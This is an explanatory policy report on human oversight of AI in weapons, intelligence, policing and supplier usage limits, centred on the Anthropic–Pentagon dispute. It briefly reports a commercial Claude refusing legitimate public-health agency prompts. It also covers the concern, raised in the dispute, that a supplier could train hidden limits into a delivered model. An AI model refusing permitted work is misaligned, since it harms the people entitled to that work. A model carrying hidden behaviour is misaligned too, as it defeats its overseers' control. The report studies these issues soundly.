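One approach is to choose rules whose violations outsiders can see. Outsiders can often tell whether a weapon attacked people or hovered over a city for six hours, but they can't tell whether its operator thought carefully. Limits on targets, area and duration, like those in the UN experts' draft, are therefore easier to check than a duty to exercise judgement. However, the evidence would usually appear only after an attack, and a weapon restricted to permitted types of target can still hit the wrong one.

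Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check the human decision itself in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a committee of researchers who favour a ban. It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code alone. A version of the scheme might work like this:

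1. After each attack, the military stores a record of what the operator saw and decided.
2. It calculates the record's code and immediately deposits the code, but not the record, with an international body.
3. If a dispute arises, inspectors ask for the record of that attack.
4. They recalculate the code. If it matches the deposited one, nobody has altered the record since.

Inspectors could also take random samples. If 5% of attacks lacked a person's approval, a sample of 60 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). To protect intelligence sources, the military could calculate a separate code for each part of a record, then reveal only the times at which the operator opened the target and approved it.

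The codes prove only that a record is unchanged, so a military could forge an approval before depositing the code. It could also leave out an attack, but this is riskier because residents and journalists may notice the damage, or satellite images may show it. Inspectors who started from a bombed building and asked for the matching record would catch a state that had none. A genuine record of an officer clicking "accept" after two seconds would also satisfy the scheme, unless the treaty set a standard for review.

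Getting a government at war to open its records to foreigners is harder. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings to the American public, so it is unlikely to give them to an international inspector. States could start with peacetime exercises, where little is at stake, and with records of old attacks.

National inspection is more realistic for now. A treaty could require each state to let an auditor outside the military sample its strike records, and to publish how many approvals the auditor found inadequate. Other governments couldn't check the records, but they could see whether the auditor existed, had access and ever reported inadequate approvals. This would work tolerably in Germany, where a minority of a committee can force an inquiry. It would achieve very little in Russia or China, whose legislatures don't challenge the armed forces, so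 rival states would still have to rely on spies and captured weapons. Ukraine already examines the Russian drones it recovers, and wreckage can at least show whether a drone had a radio link that someone could have used to stop it.

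## Independent oversight of AI in intelligence and policing

Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States already have auditors outside the intelligence agencies who supervise them and have access to secret records. The powers of these oversight bodies differ greatly.

Suppose an agency wants to copy a city's phone records and have software search them for a suspected spy's contacts. An oversight body that approves operations in advance can refuse permission. One that can halt operations already under way can make the agency stop and delete the records. Other bodies can only read the files afterwards and recommend changes.

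| Body | Before an operation | During it | Afterwards | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK judicial commissioners | Can refuse a warrant | Can refuse to renew it, or end an urgent one | Their office inspects and reports | Can compel disclosure |
| TIB (Netherlands) | Can refuse permission | Can refuse to renew it | No role | Reads each request and can ask questions |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | No veto | Can order a stop or deletion, under the temporary law of 2024 | Investigates and reports | Direct access to agency systems |
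| NSIRA (Canada) | No veto | No veto | Investigates and recommends | Everything except cabinet secrets |
| PCLOB (US) | No veto | No veto | Reviews and advises | Agency records, including classified ones |

These oversight bodies all supervise operations or data, and none licenses AI models themselves. This matters because new software can make old data far more revealing.

### Judges and warrants in Britain

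A British minister can't issue a warrant for the more intrusive powers, such as intercepting calls, until a judicial commissioner has approved it. The UK government calls this the "double-lock". In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant first, and a commissioner must review it within three working days. The commissioners are current or former senior judges, and their office, IPCO, also carries out inspections.

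The commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 applications in 2024, or roughly one in 550, in the categories for which IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives refusals. This rate understates their influence, because they asked for more information in another 93 cases and approved most of those only after the applicant had explained or revised the request. As with the Pentagon's weapon reviews, the number of refusals alone doesn't show how strict the process is.

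A warrant also contains little information about the software used to analyse the data. The commissioner decides whether collecting the data is necessary and proportionate. The application may not mention a model that the agency later buys to map everyone's friendships from the same data.

IPCO relies mainly on inspections to find such changes, and it carried out 393 inspections in 2024. In March 2025, IPCO (2025) announced that its inspectors would ask how AI increases the number of people an authority can investigate and how it changes the intrusion on their privacy. The questions cover tools that analyse intercepted data or decide what to delete, and AI features in ordinary office software. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a group of technical experts, has written the *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions about whether a model is the right tool for a task. The commissioners are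 free to ignore the panel's advice.

Inspections can uncover problems that would not appear in a warrant application. In 2023 IPCO asked the security service MI5 and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ to check their portable devices, such as laptops and USB sticks. Both found that a considerable number were missing. Some of the missing devices may have held top-secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN.

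Inspectors need access to do this. In July 2024 the foreign secretary became the first official to refuse the commissioner a document. The commissioner formally invoked his power to compel disclosure, and a new foreign secretary handed over the papers in September. Without that power, the commissioner might not have received them.

Funding is a bigger concern. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million, although applications for communications data (who contacted whom, and when) rose by 9% in 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections fewer or shallower. Inspections are the part of its work most likely to catch a misuse of AI.

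### Prior approval in the Netherlands

The Netherlands divides oversight between two bodies. One of them, the TIB, has two members with judicial experience and one technical expert. When a minister permits the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or the military one (MIVD) to hack or wiretap someone, the service must normally wait for the TIB to rule that the permission is lawful.

In 2025 the TIB ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5%. That is about 25 times the British refusal rate, but nearly 70% of the rejected requests were approved after the services corrected and resubmitted them. The remaining 60 are 1.3% of the total, still about seven times the British rate. Some of the difference is probably due to poor drafting. The TIB considered more than a quarter of the AIVD's rejections avoidable, and linked them partly to the service's decision to cut back on internal legal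 checks.

Permission usually lasts three months, so at each renewal the TIB can also consider what an operation has produced so far. It used renewals to question the bulk interception of internet cables, where the volume of data collected still seemed out of proportion to the useful intelligence.

### The Dutch temporary law

Prior approval works well for a wiretap on a known phone but less well against hackers who move to a new server every few days. The TIB decides about 96% of requests within a week, but by then the hackers may have moved again.

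A temporary law therefore took effect on 1 July 2024. Most of it applies to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. For several steps, it replaced the TIB's prior check with supervision by the CTIVD, the body that watches operations while they run:

- The head of a service can approve the exploration of a computer system before a hack.
- A service can add a target's new server or phone to a running operation without a new request, but has to notify the CTIVD.
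- A service can run automated analysis on metadata from bulk interception without the TIB's approval of that analysis.
- In all investigations, services can ask to keep a bulk dataset for another year, subject to the CTIVD's ruling. Most people in such datasets are not under investigation.

If the CTIVD rules that one of these steps is unlawful, it can end the operation, order the service to destroy the data, or both. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The law also now requires services to get the TIB's approval to collect phone traffic and location data in real time.

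If a Russian group moves to a new server on Monday, the service can follow the same day. If the supervisor, the CTIVD, finds on Friday that the server belongs to an uninvolved company, it can order the data destroyed, but analysts will have had four days to read the company's files. Because the company bears the risk of letting the service move faster, the arrangement is fair only if the CTIVD acts quickly.

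In a letter to parliament, the CTIVD (2025) reported that its full supervision began only on 1 October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. The government had promised the supervisor ten extra staff in 2022 but didn't provide office space for them. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the TIB refused to assess requests under the new law unless the CTIVD could supervise what followed.

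The late start also made the evaluation inconclusive. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2025), ministers concluded that they couldn't yet tell whether the law had achieved its aim of greater speed with adequate safeguards. The services reported working faster, but that finding came from interviews with their own staff. Only 70 of the TIB's 4,615 requests in 2025 used the new law. GroenLinks-PvdA members objected that this was not a full evaluation, according to a record from the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2026).

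The CTIVD had issued no binding rulings by December 2025. It said that milder interventions had worked, and that the services took them more seriously because a binding ruling might follow. The lack of rulings could also reflect timidity, but the CTIVD's explanation is supported by a dispute under the ordinary law, which lets it criticise operations but not stop them. The CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, says it judged some of the services' cyber-security partnerships with companies unlawful. The CTIVD first raised the issue in December 2023, but the ministers disagreed, and two years later the services were still drafting rules for the partnerships.

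The Dutch services haven't used the provision that matters most for AI, their new power to run automated analysis on intercepted metadata, because they disagree with both supervisors about the scope of the underlying law. Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026) points out that the temporary law is nevertheless the blueprint for its permanent replacement. Parliament may therefore be asked to make the provision permanent without knowing how it works in practice. A sensible condition would be to keep the TIB's check on automated analysis until the CTIVD has supervised such analysis for a year or two.

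The possibility of appeal has had mixed effects. In the only case so far, the Council of State annulled a TIB ruling that rested on mistaken facts about what the minister had permitted. But the TIB now writes much longer rulings in case they are appealed, and a few decisions have taken over four weeks, which defeats the law's purpose of saving time.

The temporary law expires in mid-2028, and the government plans to merge the two bodies. A single supervisor could compare what a service promised with what it did. But the supervisor should have different officials approve and inspect operations, so nobody reviews their own decision.

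Even a body with the CTIVD's access needs time to understand AI. It can search the services' systems directly, and their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. But it announced only in September 2025 that it would map how the services use AI, and planned to decide afterwards whether to examine the legality of that use. An earlier CTIVD study of bulk datasets led to recommendations in 2026, and the Dutch government accepted most of them in whole or in part, according to its *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026).

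No national supervisor, including the Dutch CTIVD, can investigate what foreign services do with its country's data, and supervisors in different countries aren't allowed to discuss such cases with each other. If a partner's software turned shared intercepts into a target with a score of 0.94, as in the ninety-second strike, each supervisor would see only its own country's part of the process.

### Review and advice in Canada and the United States

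Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security work in any federal department, which is an advantage when the police, the border agency and a spy agency share software. NSIRA can't stop them from using the software, although a separate Intelligence Commissioner approves some activities in advance. NSIRA's government-wide study, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was still in progress as of December 2025.

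The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. It can read classified records but can't give agencies orders. Its advice has still mattered. In 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and that it had found no case where the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year.

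The board needs three of its five members for a quorum. It had four in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the Democrats and left only Beth Williams, a Republican, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Record reports that without a quorum the board couldn't open or close projects, though staff could continue work the board had already approved.

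Two of the dismissed members sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of another agency (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

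The effects reach beyond the United States. Travis LeBlanc, one of the two, told Just Security that an agreement allowing companies to send Europeans' data to America relied substantially on the board's independent reports. The White House was able to disable the board without changing its powers. Congress could make that harder by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors and, if the Supreme Court allows such limits, by letting the president dismiss them only for misconduct.

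### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For the police, the EU has written human oversight into product law. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools and most software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. The manufacturer has to design the system so that the person overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
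- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The police force using the system has to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. Article 14's list of the abilities these people need matches two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, causal power and epistemic access, quite well. But the list doesn't mention time, so an officer with 20 seconds per match could have every ability on it and still be unable to use most of them. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch.

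As an extra safeguard for face matches, the Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and they work independently, only 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer just follows the first, 40% get through. The word "separately" suggests independent review, but the Act doesn't explicitly bar the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, so police forces should hide it.

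EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match can deprive someone of their freedom, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value. A better exception would cover only emergencies and require the second check soon afterwards.

### Live facial recognition, exclusions and delays

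The AI Act has stricter rules for live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may use it in public places only to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must also pass its own law allowing this before its police can use it.

A court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they have to stop at once and delete the data and results. This resembles the British and Dutch systems and has a similar limit, because a judge can reject an overlong watchlist but isn't there when the software misidentifies someone.

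The rules for searching recorded footage are looser. Police can request approval up to 48 hours after starting a search, and they need no approval for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. An ordinary search comparing a shop's video of a thief with a photo database would probably be exempt.

The Act's exemption for military uses also covers systems used exclusively for defence or national security. The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its user, so the Act would apply if the police used an intelligence agency's software to investigate burglaries. Oversight of intelligence work depends on national bodies such as the CTIVD.

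The ban on most live facial recognition has applied since February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police face matching, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act doesn't require a second person to confirm a police face match.

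### Wrongful arrests after human review

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry frame from a shop's video to his old driving licence photo. An analyst had passed the match on, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video had picked Williams out of a photo line-up.

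All of these checks relied on the same image, so the line-up added almost nothing and could mislead. Face-matching software searches millions of photos for the person who looks most like the thief. If it picks an innocent person, that person will probably look so much like the thief that a witness could repeat the software's mistake.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The count is a minimum and doesn't give an error rate, because many departments don't disclose their searches and some defendants never learn that police used software to identify them.

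Experiments suggest that human reviewers catch some errors but miss many. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces produced by passport software. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Police forces should therefore not assume that experience alone makes a good reviewer.

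The best field evidence comes from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six police trials of live facial recognition for a 2019 University of Essex report. The software produced 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd, and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had misidentified 14 of those 22. If all 16 rejected alerts were also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, slightly more than half.

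Since then, better software and stricter settings may have helped more than human review. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely, but they are a good reason to keep testing for it.

There is much less evidence on whether verification rules prevent wrongful arrests. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. The rule is well designed because it requires evidence that doesn't come from the photo. But no published study seems to have measured its effect, and counting wrongful arrests in one city would take years to show one. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, the city would have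 about a 30% chance of seeing none in the next two years even if the rule did nothing.

Police in New Orleans bypassed their own procedure for verifying facial recognition matches. Under the procedure, they sent photos to a state centre, which reported a match only if at least two examiners agreed. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that this had led to only one arrest since October 2022. Meanwhile, officers had been receiving alerts from a private network of live cameras. These alerts bypassed the examiners and contributed to dozens of arrests. A verification rule has to cover every source of matches, including private ones, and someone outside the police has to check that officers follow it.

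### Green's objection to oversight rules

The scholar Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, that person takes the blame, like the operators Elish described.

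Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. A police force that wanted to use face matching, for example, would have to show how many false matches its officers catch, not just promise that an officer would review each match.

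Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be there not only to correct errors but also to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or slow a process down. An officer who listens to a suspect's alibi does something useful even if she is poor at comparing faces. But this supports Green in one respect, because a government that wants a person for those reasons shouldn't present that person as a safeguard against error.

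Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a more hopeful conclusion in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He compares them to officials in a democracy, whom citizens constrain through limited terms, shared decisions and outside scrutiny rather than simply trusting them. The passport study partly supports the idea that oversight can improve, since the trained examiners did much better than everyone else. They still made many mistakes, so training doesn't remove the need to show that a particular system is good enough.

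Green's test could leave people worse off if a legislature dropped its oversight rules but never set up the approval process, because agencies might then use the same software with no human check. Legislatures can avoid this by keeping the human check and adding the duty to prove that it works.

Public approval is also difficult for intelligence agencies, because describing a tool may help its targets evade it. Supervisors with security clearance could apply Green's test on the public's behalf. For example, before a Dutch service used software to pick suspects from intercepted data, the TIB could require it to show how many planted errors its analysts had caught in a trial. The TIB would need more technical staff to judge such evidence. It had 17 people and a budget of €2.15 million in 2025, and only one of its three members is a technical expert.

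## Usage limits set by AI suppliers

Supervisors such as the TIB have few technical experts, while the company that built a model may employ hundreds of people who know how it fails. Some suppliers have used that knowledge to limit what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with their models. But suppliers have commercial interests, and on classified networks they see very little of what their customers do.

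### What a supplier can control

A supplier can forbid certain uses in its contract or in a usage policy (a set of rules that customers accept). It can also train the model to refuse some requests, run safety software that blocks others, monitor how customers use the model, and stop serving those who break the rules. All of these can work on an ordinary commercial service, but the supplier has no access to a classified network.

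The fullest public account of the remaining controls comes from a lawsuit by Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the controls on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. The government did not dispute the main facts.

| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on classified networks |
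|---|---|---|
| Contract and usage policy | Forbids a use | Forbids a use, but Anthropic can't enforce the rule technically |
| Training | Can make the model refuse | Can make the model refuse |
| Safety software | Detects some harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Can't intervene |
| Monitoring | Works in real time | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can end a customer's access | Anthropic can't shut down or alter a delivered model, only decline to supply the next one |

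Training is the only technical control that still works after delivery, but it is crude. A model might refuse to identify everyone who attended a protest but still match two lists of device numbers for an analyst, because nothing in the request shows that the devices belong to protesters. Training and safety software can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

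A usage policy can describe a forbidden use much more precisely. But Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a news report or an official inquiry.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

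That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

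On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential.

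Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later took a narrower position, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

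The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. In the memo, Michael also criticized the company because its leadership had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

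On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here", but they never reached an agreement.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had based the designation on two laws. It won the first ruling in California but lost the first in Washington, where the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during an active war.

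Lin issued her full ruling in California on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic couldn't access models it had delivered. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and violated the law on supply chain risks. Her order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

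The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The wording of the laws may partly explain the different results. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

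Katsas's concern is technically sound, because a supplier could train hidden limits into a model before delivering it, and the Pentagon's tests might miss them. But any supplier could do this, including one that accepted all the Pentagon's terms, and refusing a use openly doesn't show that a company would secretly sabotage its product.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that distrust is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and argued that not buying from Anthropic would have been less intrusive than the designation. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and faced a "very real prospect of new red lines".

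On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

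For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Yet Lin's ruling cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

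### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It published three limits that sounded much like Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract wording that OpenAI released was looser. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require such control. Because the clause relies on existing rules, it adds little to the Pentagon's own restrictions and would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed them. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. This ban would rule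 out the protest search more clearly than the Coons-Reed bill does.

OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. This gave OpenAI some means of noticing violations of its rules, which were looser than Anthropic's. Anthropic couldn't enforce its stricter rules. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a rival. Outsiders can't judge how well the safety software works without knowing what it blocks and whether the Pentagon can have it changed.

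Other suppliers seem to have asked for less. According to press reports, xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work in February. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives the company no right to veto lawful operations, which makes the wording closer to a statement of intent than a limit.

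In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which doesn't give the terms. Hegseth's January order suggests that all the agreements include the "any lawful use" wording. Publishing the clauses on permitted uses would reveal no military secrets and would let Congress see how much the companies' limits differ.

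### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, the June memorandum, the White House directed national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

The memorandum and the fact sheet differ slightly on disabling a system. In the memorandum, approval seems to apply only to modifications, so a company shouldn't have the power to disable a system at all. The fact sheet allows a company to do so with prior approval. Either way, a company can't withdraw a model from military use on its own, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out.

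The clause directs agencies, not companies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the clause to appear in government contracts. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The clause does not require a company to sign a new contract or supply its next model.

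The clause would have changed little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic already couldn't switch off. It matters more when a supplier runs the model on its own servers. The memorandum says no company should have the power to prevent use, but OpenAI arguably has that power if its safety software can block a military user's request.

The military has good reason to want this protection. If a supplier cut off a model over a contract dispute while soldiers were using it to sort radar tracks during a rocket attack, they might lose track of incoming rockets. Ukraine had a similar problem in 2022, when Musk refused to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major escalation, but whatever the merits of his decision, Ukrainian voters had no say in it.

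But the clause also removes a means of intervention. Suppose a supplier learns from its commercial customers that a new version of its model often overlooks schools in satellite images. It could withdraw that version from those customers within an hour, but it would need the government's approval to disable it for the military. Targeting staff might keep using it while officials decided.

The government could keep most of the protection and still let suppliers help. Contracts could require suppliers to report serious faults immediately, and could name an official with the authority to suspend the model at any hour. If the official kept the model in use, the Pentagon would have to record the reason and warn its users. Soldiers under fire could then keep using a flawed model that was better than nothing, while staff planning the following week's strikes could stop using it.

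The memorandum retains human control by requiring AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and correct problems. It gives that control to the government alone. However, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight mechanism to enforce its ban on unauthorised surveillance, so commanders and agency heads have to police themselves.

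### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Its directors answer to shareholders, and its rules can change with its management. If suppliers have different rules, the same lawful mission could be allowed with one model and forbidden with another.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, emphasises the uncertainty this creates. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the risk of relying on a company that reserves control over lawful military uses, but he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

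Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He based the proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A helicopter maker can similarly set a maximum load without taking command of the air force, and a pilot who exceeds it may crash. The comparison fits autonomous weapons fairly well but surveillance poorly, because Anthropic objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that the software might work too well.

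Under a contract that allows "all lawful uses", the government's own lawyers also decide much of what is permitted. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency holds that it needs no warrant to search phone-location data it has bought, and that view would in practice determine whether it could use a model for the search. A supplier's refusal in this case might protect people whom Congress hasn't yet protected, but the same power would let a company refuse work that Congress had explicitly approved.

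The timing of a supplier's refusal matters a great deal. If a limit is in the contract from the start, the Pentagon can plan around it or buy something else. Needing the supplier to approve exceptions during an operation is much more dangerous for the people relying on it, because an officer with ninety seconds to decide can't wait for a company to return a call. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, his objection to that arrangement was sound, but it didn't justify treating the company as a saboteur.

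Limits set by one supplier are also a weak safeguard for the public. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If eight suppliers each independently had a 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all eight would refuse it in only 1 of 256 cases. A company's refusal can delay a use and draw attention to it, as the bills that followed this dispute show, but it will rarely stop a government that is determined to proceed.

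Different people should settle the two restrictions that Anthropic kept. Whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is mostly a technical question. Suppliers should have to disclose known failures, which the Pentagon's test office could then check in realistic conditions. Congress, rather than a supplier or defence secretary, should decide whether the government may search a city's phone records for protesters. If Congress allowed such searches, a company that still objected could turn down the work, and the Pentagon could hire another.
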